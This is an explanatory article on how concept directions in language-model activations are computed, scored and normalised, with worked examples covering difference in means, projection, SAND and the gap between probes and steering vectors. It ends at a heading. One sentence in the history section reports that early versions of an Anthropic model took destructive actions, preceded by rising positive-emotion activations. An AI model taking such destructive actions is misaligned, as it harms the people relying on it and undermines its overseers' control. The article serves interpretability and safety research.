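# Concept directions in neural network activations: how they are found, scored and normalised

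## Activations, directions and projection scores

A concept direction is a vector that researchers take to represent a concept, such as anger, honesty or the topic of weddings, inside a neural network. They find it by running two or more sets of examples through the network and comparing the internal numbers, called activations, that each set produces. Multiplying the activations for any new text by this vector gives a score, and most users take a high score to mean that the concept is strongly present. Adding the vector to the activations while the network runs can also change what the network writes. Neither use requires retraining the model, and at least one AI developer now reports results from both in the safety documents for its new models.

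### From text to activations

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer has two parts: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feedforward network, which works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector at a position. Each computes a vector of its own and adds it to what is already there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the usual reference for the picture is Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), from the company that develops the Claude models. After layer ℓ the total at one position is

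h(ℓ) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)],

where h(0) is the starting vector and a and m are what attention and the feedforward network add in each layer.

An activation, also called a hidden state, is the vector a network computes at one layer and one token position. GPT-2-XL, an older model used in many steering experiments, has 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers each, so a paragraph of 100 tokens yields 4,800 activations. In models of this type, an activation depends only on the text up to its position. Only the last token's activations can therefore reflect the whole text, which is one reason many studies measure there.

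Although the residual stream is a sum, adding a vector at layer 10 does not simply shift the total at layer 30 by that vector. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that every later block takes the altered stream as input and passes it through non-linear functions and a rescaling step. The later contributions therefore change too, in ways that no simple function of the added vector predicts. Whether directions mean anything is an empirical question about trained models, because the architecture alone does not guarantee it.

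### Length, dot product, cosine and projection

Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose comparing angry and calm texts produces the vector (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the vector by 5 gives u = (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction and has length 1.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For an activation A = (4, 3) and a unit-length direction u = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. This is the projection score, which measures how far A extends along u. The projection itself is the vector 4.8u = (2.88, 3.84). The remainder of A, (1.12, −0.84), is perpendicular to u and adds nothing to the score. The cosine score is the projection score divided by the length of A, here 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between A and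 u.

A second activation, B = (10, 0), has a projection score of 6 and a cosine of 0.6. B has a higher projection score than A but a lower cosine, and both calculations are correct. If the direction had not been scaled to length one, the dot products would have been 24 for A and 30 for B. Each is five times the projection score, so they carry the same information.

Intuition from two dimensions fails in one respect. In a space of 1,600 dimensions two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√1600, or 0.025 in either direction. There is room for a great many nearly perpendicular concept directions, and a cosine of 0.2, which would look negligible on paper, lies far outside what chance would give. (Real activations are not random vectors, so this is a rough yardstick only.)

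### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason for expecting a concept to have a direction is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the term's popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who used it to mean that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. A feature here is any property of the input that someone might want to measure or change. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic and a co-author of the 2022 paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the wording was confusing because it conflated the idea that each feature occupies a single dimension with the idea that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thought the second idea mattered far more, and he divided it into two parts. Hewitt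 (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes both parts in full to argue from steering experiments that nobody should build on either.

The first part of Olah's account is composition as addition, which means that each feature present adds its vector to the activation, so two features together give the sum of their vectors. The second is intensity as scaling, which means that a stronger feature adds a longer multiple of the same vector. In Olah's example, when a text probably refers to Monday but leaves some doubt, the Monday vector tends to be shorter.

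It is the second part that licenses anyone to read a score as an amount. Write an activation as h = b + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where w₁ is the vector for anger, x₁ is its intensity, the later terms belong to other features and b is a constant background. Let u be the unit vector along w₁. The projection score is then

u·h = u·b + x₁‖w₁‖ + x₂(u·w₂) + …

where ‖w₁‖ is the length of w₁. If the other features' vectors are nearly perpendicular to u, their terms almost vanish, and the score is a constant plus a fixed multiple of x₁. A higher score means more intensity, and equal steps in the score are equal steps in intensity. Suppose instead that only addition held. A network could then use one vector for mild annoyance and another, pointing somewhere else entirely, for rage. Features would still combine by addition and a classifier might still separate angry texts from calm ones, but the score along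 any single direction could fall as the anger rose. Detection can survive that. Reading 6 as more anger than 3 cannot.

Even if both parts hold, the score still includes the constant u·b. A score of zero therefore does not necessarily mean that the concept is absent, and "twice as angry" has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point.

What x₁ measures may depend on the kind of feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) separates properties that come in degrees, such as loudness or redness, from those that do not. For loudness, the magnitude may follow how loud the described scene is. For an entity, or a property that a thing either has or lacks, the magnitude is better read as how strongly the text evokes it for the purpose of predicting the next token. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) raises the possibility of a third kind, "value-coding"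 features, in which the position along a direction encodes a quantity such as a city's coordinate. A score on a latitude direction would then be a position on a scale rather than an amount of latitude.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses has a linear direction, has counterexamples. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* offers a partial defence, since such circles can arise when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional and linear. The weak version, that some features have linear directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed case is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best illustration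 is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations, identified the pieces on the board with only 62 to 75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but with 99% accuracy at the fourth layer when the labels were "mine" and "yours". A researcher who had tried only the obvious first pair would have wrongly concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

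### Reading and writing

Reading takes an activation and returns a score. Writing, or steering, changes the activation before the model continues its computation. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gives simple forms of both. Its reading method takes the dot product of the activation with the concept vector. Its writing methods either add a multiple of the vector or remove the activation's component along it by subtracting the projection. With the numbers above, adding 2u to A gives (5.2, 4.6) and raises the score from 4.8 to 6.8, while removing the component leaves (1.12, −0.84) and a score of zero. This arithmetic works for any direction, even a meaningless one, so experiments are needed to find out how the altered activation affects the later layers. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a vector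 from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt and added it to activations inside GPT-2-XL. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without the vector.

A direction can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about the concept. Lee and colleagues insist that whether the rest of the network uses that information is a separate claim that needs an intervention. Zou and colleagues likewise warn that a direction that works well for reading a concept may not work well for controlling it, and they put more trust in reading methods that can also steer the model.

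One reason for the gap is geometric. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that best reads it out, using "cat" and "happy" as the example. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the network represents cat as (1, 0) and happy as (0.6, 0.8), a happy text with no cat in it still scores 0.6 on the cat vector. The probe (1, −0.75) avoids this error because it gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy. But this probe equals about 1.56 times the cat vector minus 0.94 times the happy vector, so steering with it adds cat and also subtracts happy.

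Scoring with a direction and steering with it sometimes give consistent results. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and correlated its preferences with the scores of emotion directions on the words describing each activity. They then steered with 35 of those directions. Directions whose scores had tracked preference more closely also shifted preference more when used for steering, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 35. This is good evidence that the directions influence preferences as well as correlating with them, though only for one model and one kind of choice.

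### From image models to system cards

Vector arithmetic on concepts goes back at least to the word embeddings of 2013, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector near "queen". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied user-defined concepts to image classifiers. They collected photographs of a concept such as stripes, trained a linear classifier to tell their activations from those of random photographs, and called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. Their main measure was the share of a class's images, such as those of zebras, for which a small step along the vector would raise the network's output for that class, rather than a projection score. They also ranked images by cosine with the vector, and when they ranked pictures of stripes against a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest.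 In 2023 the activation addition of Turner and colleagues and the representation engineering of Zou and colleagues applied related methods to language models. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, presented reading and control as two steps of one procedure. In April 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues, at Anthropic, published vectors for 171 emotion words. Days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview used such vectors in a safety assessment, together with "persona vectors" for personality traits. In early versions of that model, activation along directions for positive emotions rose before destructive actions, and these directions also made those actions more likely.

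### The choices behind a published score

Getting from the word "anger" to a number in a report requires seven decisions. The table compares the emotion study's decisions with different ones from other work.

| Choice | Sofroniew and colleagues | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Example sets | Stories written by the model itself, 1,200 for each emotion | Turner and colleagues: one pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate" |
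| Layer | About two-thirds of the way through the model | Turner and colleagues: layer 6 of 48 worked best for weddings |
| Token positions | Every token of a story from the 50th on | Zou and colleagues: the last token of a question about the concept |
| Direction estimator | Mean for one emotion minus the mean across emotions, after removal of components common in neutral text | Kim and colleagues: the weights of a linear classifier |
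| Zero point | For cosine scores, a right angle between activation and vector | Lee and colleagues: the constant term of a fitted probe |
| Scale | Cosine for short test prompts, dataset percentiles for highlighted passages | Zou and colleagues: the plain dot product |
| Pooling over tokens | None for the test prompts: a single token just before the reply | Anthropic, with a related kind of learned feature: the maximum over a whole transcript |

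The example sets, layer, token positions and estimator determine the vector. The zero point, scale and pooling then determine the score a text receives. Token positions matter at both steps, because the tokens used to find the direction can differ from the tokens scored later. For example, the emotion vectors come from the body of third-person stories, while the scores for the test prompts come from the colon after the word "Assistant". Pooling can matter as much as the direction itself. Taking the maximum lets one token in a transcript of thousands produce a high score, while averaging over the same transcript would give that token very little effect.

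## Computing a direction from contrasting sets of examples

Most concept directions come from a subtraction. The researcher averages the activations of examples that have the concept, averages those of examples that lack it, and subtracts the second average from the first. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write this difference in means, scaled to length one, as

u = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖,

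where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the positive examples (those with the concept) and μ⁻ that of the negative ones, at the same layer and token position. The arithmetic takes a line or two of code. Choosing the examples is harder, because every way in which the two sets differ on average ends up in the vector.

### The difference in means, step by step

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes one implementation in detail. The thesis uses Contrastive Activation Addition, which extends Turner and colleagues' single pair of prompts to hundreds of pairs. It applies the method to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

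The examples come from 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each with 1,000 questions about one behaviour. For example, a question in the dataset on short-sightedness offers $10 now or $100 after a week. Braun turns each question into two texts that differ only in the last token, which is the letter of an answer. Here, the positive text ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the negative text with the letter of the patient one. Each vector uses 250 questions.

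Braun then runs both texts through the model and stores the residual stream after layer 13 at the answer letter, the first position where the texts differ. At each earlier position, the activations are identical because the text up to that point is the same, so their difference would be zero.

The last step is to average and subtract. The mean of the 250 differences equals the difference between the two means, so the vector doesn't depend on which positive is paired with which negative. Pairing does, however, control the content of the two sets. If the impatient answer were always B, the vector would include whatever the model computes for "B" as opposed to "A". Balancing the letters across questions cancels this in the average, although each single difference still contains it, with one sign for half the questions and the opposite sign for the rest.

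There is no theory for choosing the layer. Braun took layer 13 from earlier work on the same model. Zhu and Zhu tried nine layers, from 10% to 90% of the model's depth, and used 50 held-out examples to choose the layer and steering strength together. They chose the combination that scored highest for the target behaviour while keeping at least 80% of the model's score on a general capability test. A layer chosen this way for steering may not be the best one for detecting the concept.

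The linear picture of the previous section explains why subtraction should isolate a concept at all. Averaging h = b + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … over each set and subtracting gives

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (x̄₁⁺ − x̄₁⁻)w₁ + (x̄₂⁺ − x̄₂⁻)w₂ + …,

where the bars mark averages. The background b cancels. A feature other than the target cancels only if its average intensity is the same in both sets, and Zhu and Zhu state the same condition for their formula. The condition concerns averages, so individual texts can differ as much as they like.

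### A contaminated direction and its repair

Suppose activations have only two entries, with the concept along the first axis and text length along the second. The positive examples are (3, 3) and (5, 5), with mean (4, 4). The negatives are (1, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 2). The difference in means is (3, 2).

The positives have 3 more units of the concept on average, but they are also 2 units longer, and the vector includes both differences. Scaled to unit norm, it is (0.83, 0.55). Two more units of the concept raise a text's score along this direction by 1.66, and so do three more units of length. The two negatives have the same amount of the concept but score 1.39 and 2.50 because their lengths differ.

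The repair is to subtract the vector's component along the nuisance axis. For a vector v and a unit-length nuisance direction n, the repaired vector is v − (v·n)n. Here n is (0, 1) and v·n is 2, so (3, 2) becomes (3, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to unit length. Both negatives now score 1, and the positives score 3 and 5.

Negatives with the same average length as the positives would have made the projection unnecessary. If the negatives are (1, 2) and (1, 6), their mean is (1, 4) and the subtraction gives (3, 0) directly, even though neither negative matches a positive in length. When there is a choice, balancing the negatives is safer than projection. Projection requires the researcher to have thought of the nuisance and to have a direction for it, which in a real network must also be estimated, for example from the difference in means between long and short texts. Projection also removes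 any part of the concept that lies along the nuisance direction. If the true concept vector were (3, 1), projection would still return (3, 0), and the result would not show that anything was lost.

### Matched pairs, opposite instructions and one class against many

Braun's answer pairs follow the matched design, in which two texts differ only in the concept, as nearly as the researcher can manage. A pair can still differ in unintended ways. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Adding the pair "uncle" and "aunt" reduces the influence of the last two differences but keeps the difference in gender, which is why many pairs are better than one. Matching is also difficult when no small edit to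 a text can add or remove the concept.

A researcher can instead give the model the same task under different instructions. Zhu and Zhu took 50 mathematics problems and appended to each an instruction about how to format the final answer. They then subtracted the mean activation for the plain problems from the mean for the instructed ones, both at the last token of the prompt. The mathematics cancels because the problems are the same, but only one set includes an instruction, so the vector may partly represent having been told to do something. Braun's version avoids this by using an instruction on both sides, one encouraging the behaviour and the other discouraging it.

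Some studies do not match their positive and negative examples on other features. To compute a safety direction, Zhu and Zhu took positives from a dataset of benign examples and negatives from a separate dataset of harmful ones. The two datasets are likely to differ in subject matter and phrasing as well as in harmfulness, and the direction obtained by subtraction includes all of these differences.

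*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a short paper from the same project as the thesis, compared seven kinds of training prompt on the 36 datasets. Each kind used a different combination of a filled-in answer, an instruction and five worked examples. Vectors made from the same questions with different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Vectors from all seven kinds steered in the intended direction on average, and no kind was clearly best. A behaviour that was easy to steer with one kind tended to be easy to steer with the others.

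A cosine of 0.07 in 4,096 dimensions is above the chance level of about 0.016, but the two vectors are still nearly perpendicular. So the name of a behaviour is not enough to identify a direction, even within one model and one layer. Anyone who refers to "the" honesty direction should say which prompts produced it.

With more than two classes, the natural comparison is between one class and the average of them all. For emotion number k out of K, the vector is

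v(k) = μ(k) − [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(K)] / K.

With K = 2 this gives half the ordinary difference in means, so the method generalises that subtraction. The researcher doesn't need to invent an opposite for every class, which would be hard for one like "nostalgic". But each vector now depends on the whole list. The anger vector represents anger relative to the average emotion on the list, and adding twenty cheerful words would shift every existing vector by the same amount. The vectors also sum to zero before any further processing, so they cannot all be linearly independent. An emotion whose mean is close to the overall average gets a short vector, and scaling that vector to length one magnifies any noise in it.

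### How the emotion vectors were made

Sofroniew and colleagues used this design for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their recipe shows most of the available precautions in one place.

The model wrote 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a chef receiving a harsh review or two roommates disagreeing about a pet. This produced 205,200 stories. Every emotion has the same number of stories on each topic, so the later subtraction cancels the topics' average contribution, even though a topic like the harsh review suggests some emotions more than others.

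The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. Without the ban, a vector for desperation could have detected little more than the word "desperate". To check that the stories still conveyed the emotions, the researchers read ten randomly chosen stories for each of thirty emotions.

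For each story, they averaged the residual stream over all token positions from the 50th onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then, while the opening words might suit any story on the topic. Averaging over these tokens also reduces the influence of individual words. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions, which removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction written by the same model.

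The resulting vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To deal with this, the researchers had the model write neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant about programming, factual questions, work and other practical matters. The prompt for these banned feelings of every kind, down to pleasantries such as "Great question!". They applied principal component analysis to the activations. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to it, and so on. They kept the top components, as many as it took to explain 50% of the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector:

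v → v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − …,

where p₁, p₂ and the rest are the components, each of length one. This is the step from (3, 2) to (3, 0), repeated for several axes. The reasoning is that if activations vary a great deal along some direction when no emotion is present, an emotion vector that leans that way will produce scores that rise and fall for irrelevant reasons.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the projection reduced some of the fluctuation in scores from token to token. They also found that their qualitative findings held with the unprojected vectors, so the choice of 50% did not produce those findings. As a further check, they computed which output tokens each vector makes more likely. The vector for "desperate" makes the token "desperate" more likely, even though the prompt had kept that word out of the stories used to compute the vector.

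The recipe probably leaves some confounds from the dataset in the vectors, as the study acknowledges. The projection can remove only those that vary in the neutral dialogues. In two of the study's five sample stories for "nervous", a character wipes their palms on their jeans. If that habit runs through the other stories for that emotion, the vector for nervousness includes some of it, because neither the subtraction nor the projection can separate a symptom that the model overuses from the emotion itself.

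### Principal components and scaled differences

A common alternative to the mean is the first principal component of the paired differences, which Zou and colleagues used in much of their work. The worked example shows one problem with it. If we pair (3, 3) with (1, 3) and (5, 5) with (1, 1), the differences are (2, 0) and (4, 4), and their mean is (3, 2) as before. Standard principal component analysis subtracts this mean before finding the direction of greatest variation. That removes the difference the pairs have in common and leaves only their deviations from it, (−1, −2) and (1, 2). The first component therefore lies along (1, 2), which is mostly text length.

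Reversing the subtraction for half the pairs avoids this. The differences (2, 0) and (−4, −4) have mean (−1, −2), and subtracting it leaves (3, 2) and (−3, −2), so the first component again lies along the line of the mean difference. But the variance is the same along (0.83, 0.55) and (−0.83, −0.55), so the software may return either. The researcher has to use the labels to choose the sign that gives positive examples the higher average score.

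Nguyen and Leng propose a variant of the mean called SAND (Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences), which divides each difference by its length before adding them up. In a plain sum, a difference of length 10 has ten times the influence of one of length 1. For the differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10), the plain sum is (2, 10), which the third difference dominates, while the SAND sum is (2, 1).

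They derive this rule by modelling the scaled differences d₁, d₂, … as random draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution on the unit sphere, whose density at d is proportional to exp(κ m·d). The unit vector m is the true concept direction, and κ measures how tightly the draws cluster around it. The log-likelihood is then a constant plus κ m·(d₁ + d₂ + …). This is greatest when m points in the same direction as the sum, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of m is the sum scaled to unit length.

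Unlike the plain mean, SAND depends on how the examples are paired. The pairs above give (0.92, 0.38), which is less contaminated by text length than the mean difference at (0.83, 0.55). Swapping the two negatives gives differences of (2, 2) and (4, 2) and a SAND direction of (0.81, 0.58), which is slightly more contaminated than the mean difference. Scaling the differences limits the influence of large ones but does not specifically remove confounds. Scaling each activation to length one before subtracting is a different operation, and a riskier one, because it would make (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5) identical even though the last two have much more of the concept.

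Nguyen and Leng compared SAND with principal components on Llama 2 models, using each method's direction to pick out correct answers. Averaged over three model sizes, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around tempting falsehoods, was 62.3% with SAND and 60.7% with principal components. The gap was wider on OpenBookQA, a general-knowledge test (64.2% against 59.2%), and very small on CommonsenseQA (69.0% against 68.7%).

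Nguyen and Leng also steered Llama 2-7B on 15 prompts that the model would most likely continue with "king". Adding the SAND direction for "male to female" made "queen" more likely relative to "king", and adding the one for "lowercase to uppercase" made "King" more likely relative to "king". The principal-component directions moved the probabilities the wrong way in both cases. Nguyen and Leng conclude that principal components failed to capture the concepts. But the right directions with their signs flipped would produce the same reversal, so these two results leave open whether the method failed. A flipped sign can't explain the result of a third test, in which the principal-component direction for "French to Spanish" pushed towards capitals. That direction should have left capitalisation alone, and reversing its sign would only make it push away from capitals.

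This gives little reason to prefer SAND to the ordinary difference in means, because the two gave very similar directions, even with only six examples. Nguyen and Leng suspect that this is because transformer activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone. A simpler explanation may be that few differences are much longer than the rest, so scaling them has little effect. When Braun divided the length of each difference by the average for its dataset, all 36 distributions were roughly bell-shaped with similar spreads.

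### Checking whether a direction is well defined

The subtraction returns a vector for any two sets of text, even random ones, so one check is to repeat it with different examples. Braun computed vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and compared them with the vector from a full set of 500. For most of the 36 datasets, the average cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun and colleagues add that vectors from only 5 to 30 examples vary too much to reveal differences between prompt types, whereas with 200 to 500 examples the cosine between repeats exceeds 0.99. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, resampled classifier-based directions 1,000 times per concept for a similar reason.

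Stability is easy to achieve, though, so it is weak evidence that the vector captures the concept. Suppose that each difference has a cosine of only 0.3 with the true direction and the rest is independent noise. Averaging 250 differences shrinks the noise by a factor of about 16, which gives the mean a cosine of 0.98 with the true direction. The mean is stable even though it doesn't describe any individual example well. Contamination is just as stable, because if the positive examples are always longer than the negative ones, the vector computed from any subset will partly reflect length.

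Braun therefore used two further measures. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean. It depends on the pairing, even though the mean does not. In the worked example it is 0.91 with the pairs used for the principal components and 0.99 once the negatives change places. Separation concerns the projection scores of the two sets along the difference-in-means line. The thesis measures it with the discriminability index

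d′ = |mean positive score − mean negative score| / √[(variance of positive scores + variance of negative scores) / 2],

which is the gap between the sets in units of their typical spread. In the worked example d′ is 3.4 along the contaminated direction and 4.2 after the removal of text length.

Braun and colleagues compared both measures with how well steering worked on 500 new questions per dataset. They steered by adding the unscaled difference in means at layer 13, then measured the change in the gap between the model's raw output scores for the two answers. The average change was in the intended direction, but the gap moved the opposite way on about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50%, no better than chance, in the worst.

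The geometry of the training examples predicted much of this variation. The individual differences pointed largely the same way as their mean in the six most steerable datasets, but were widely scattered in the six least steerable, where some were perpendicular to the mean. The scores of positive and negative examples along the line formed tight, separate clusters for behaviours that were easy to steer, and overlapped for those that were not. Both measures correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. Braun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that some behaviours have no single coherent direction that subtraction could find. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited to one fairly old model, multiple-choice questions and one steering method.

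*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, across 50 behaviours, the size of the mean activation difference between positive and negative examples had no meaningful relationship with how well the steered model expressed the trait. Most of the apparent conflict with the earlier result disappears because d′ divides the difference in means by the standard deviation of the scores, so a long vector can still separate two sets badly. A gap of 10 with a standard deviation of 20 gives a d′ of 0.5, while a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4. Some conflict may remain, since Braun found that the more steerable datasets also had longer individual differences. However, those 36 datasets share a single question format, which may make lengths more comparable there than across a more varied set of behaviours.

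*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) supports the measures that take spread and agreement into account. It examined vectors from Contrastive Activation Addition in several model families. For each vector, it measured alignment with individual examples and ratios of the mean difference to the variance within each set, and it described the shape of the two clouds of activations. Simple measures of separation correlated consistently with steerability, even after the study controlled for the main confounders.

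The same study tested its measures in a synthetic setting with known feature vectors and found that they strongly tracked how closely the estimated direction aligned with the true one. This makes the measures useful for reading as well as for steering, but they guard only against noise and can miss a confound such as text length. Suppose that both positives in the worked example had a text length of 5 and both negatives a text length of 1. The difference in means would be (3, 4), with a larger component for text length than for the concept, and d′ along it would be 11.8. Removing text length from the direction would bring d′ back down to 4.2, so a researcher who chose the direction with the better separation would wrongly choose the one that includes text length.

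## Mean difference or classifier weights: the role of covariance

A difference in means depends only on the averages of the two example sets. The weights of a linear probe trained on the same activations also depend on how individual examples scatter around those averages, so they can point in quite a different direction. The probe cancels correlated noise, which helps explain why it often separates the examples better but makes a worse steering vector.

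### Why the best separator can differ from the mean difference

Suppose activations have two entries. The negative examples have mean (0, 0) and the positive examples have mean (1, 0), so the difference in means is δ = (1, 0). Within each set, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both rise with the formality of the text.

A negative text at (1.5, 1.5) and a positive one at (0.5, −0.5) score 1.5 and 0.5 when projected onto δ, which is the wrong order. The second entry has the same average in both sets, so it is useless for detecting the concept on its own. But it varies with how formal each text is, so it can be used to estimate roughly how much formality has added to the first entry. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first gives 0.3 for the negative text and 0.9 for the positive one. This is the dot product with (1, −0.8), a direction about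 39 degrees away from δ.

The weights come from the within-class covariance matrix Σ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and its other cells measure how far pairs of entries rise and fall together within a set. Here it has 1s on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. For any weights w, the gap between the two mean scores is w·δ, and the variance of the scores within a set is wᵀΣw. The separation d′ of the previous section is therefore

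d′ = |w·δ| / √(wᵀΣw).

The linear discriminant, which goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher, is the w that makes this ratio as large as possible.

Whitening gives a short derivation. Choose a matrix W so that the new coordinates Wh have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations within a set. This means that WΣWᵀ is the identity matrix, and hence that WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Now the noise is the same in every direction, so the best direction is simply the one with the widest gap between the means, which is the new mean difference Wδ. In whitened coordinates, then, the discriminant and the difference in means coincide. Its score for an activation h, rewritten in the original coordinates, is

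(Wδ)·(Wh) = δᵀWᵀWh = (Σ⁻¹δ)·h,

which gives w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Keeping the first entry and replacing the second with (h₂ − 0.8h₁)/0.6 whitens the example and changes the mean difference to (1, −1.33). In the original coordinates, Σ⁻¹δ is (2.78, −2.22), a multiple of (1, −0.8).

Along δ, the gap between the means and the standard deviation are both 1, so the separation d′ (the gap divided by the standard deviation) is 1.0. Along (1, −0.8), the gap is still 1, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6 and the separation is 1.67. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For Gaussian sets, it equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so it rises from 0.76 along δ to 0.88 along (1, −0.8).

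The covariance adjustment accounts for variation within each set but does not remove a confound between the sets. In the last example of the previous section, text length differs between the sets but is constant within each, so the discriminant would put nearly all its weight on length.

### Estimating the covariance in thousands of dimensions

For activations of 4,096 numbers, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct values, and a study may have only a thousand labelled examples to estimate them from. The estimate then has no inverse, because the examples within each set do not vary at all in some directions. Along such a direction, all the positive training examples can have one score and all the negative ones another. The separation on the training data is then infinite, but it does not show how well the direction will separate new texts.

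Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoid this by adding a constant λ to every variance before inverting the matrix:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix and the result is scaled to length one. As λ grows, the correlations matter less and the direction turns towards δ. In the worked example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), which is 22 degrees from δ and has an AUROC of 0.84. The difference in means is the far end of this family, where λ is infinite.

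The same λ has very different effects in different models. The average variance per entry, which Sadeghi and Becker call τ, was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so they express λ in multiples of τ.

Most researchers train their probes by logistic regression instead of using this formula. With unlimited data from Gaussian sets that share a covariance, logistic regression also finds the direction of Σ⁻¹δ. With fewer examples than dimensions, the direction it finds depends on the penalty for large weights. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the direction approaches the one that leaves the widest margin between the nearest examples of the two sets. Two probes trained on the same data with different penalties can therefore have different directions, so papers should report the penalty with the probe direction.

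### Filters and patterns

Stefan Haufe and colleagues explained in 2014 why researchers should not read the weights of a brain-imaging classifier as a map of the brain activity behind a task. The weights are a filter that extracts a signal from the measurements, and they can look quite different from the pattern, which shows how the signal appears in those measurements.

*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a later brain-imaging study, gives an extreme example of this. One measurement equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and a second measurement is that noise alone. Adding them recovers the quantity exactly, so a perfect predictor weights them equally, even though the second is unrelated to the quantity.

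To turn a filter into a pattern, multiply it by the covariance of all the activations, with both sets pooled. Each entry of the result is the covariance between one entry of the activation and the filter's score. In the worked example, pooling two equally large sets raises the variance of the first entry to 1.25, because the sets have different means there. The pattern for the filter (1, −0.8) is then

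(1.25 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 − 0.8 × 1) = (0.61, 0),

which points along δ. Sadeghi and Becker show that this holds in general: the pattern of the linear discriminant is always a multiple of the difference in means.

Steering with the filter lowers the second entry by 0.8 for every unit it adds to the first. If later layers use the second entry as a sign of formality, the steered text will also become less formal. Steering with the "cat" probe in the first section likewise subtracted "happy". The filter is also less efficient, since a step of length 1 along it moves the activation only 0.78 along δ. Finally, the discriminant gives extra weight to directions in which activations vary little, so steering along it can produce activations that ordinary text rarely does.

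This argument assumes that the model responds mainly to the displacement between natural positive and negative examples. Only experiments can establish that.

### Probes and activations as different kinds of vector

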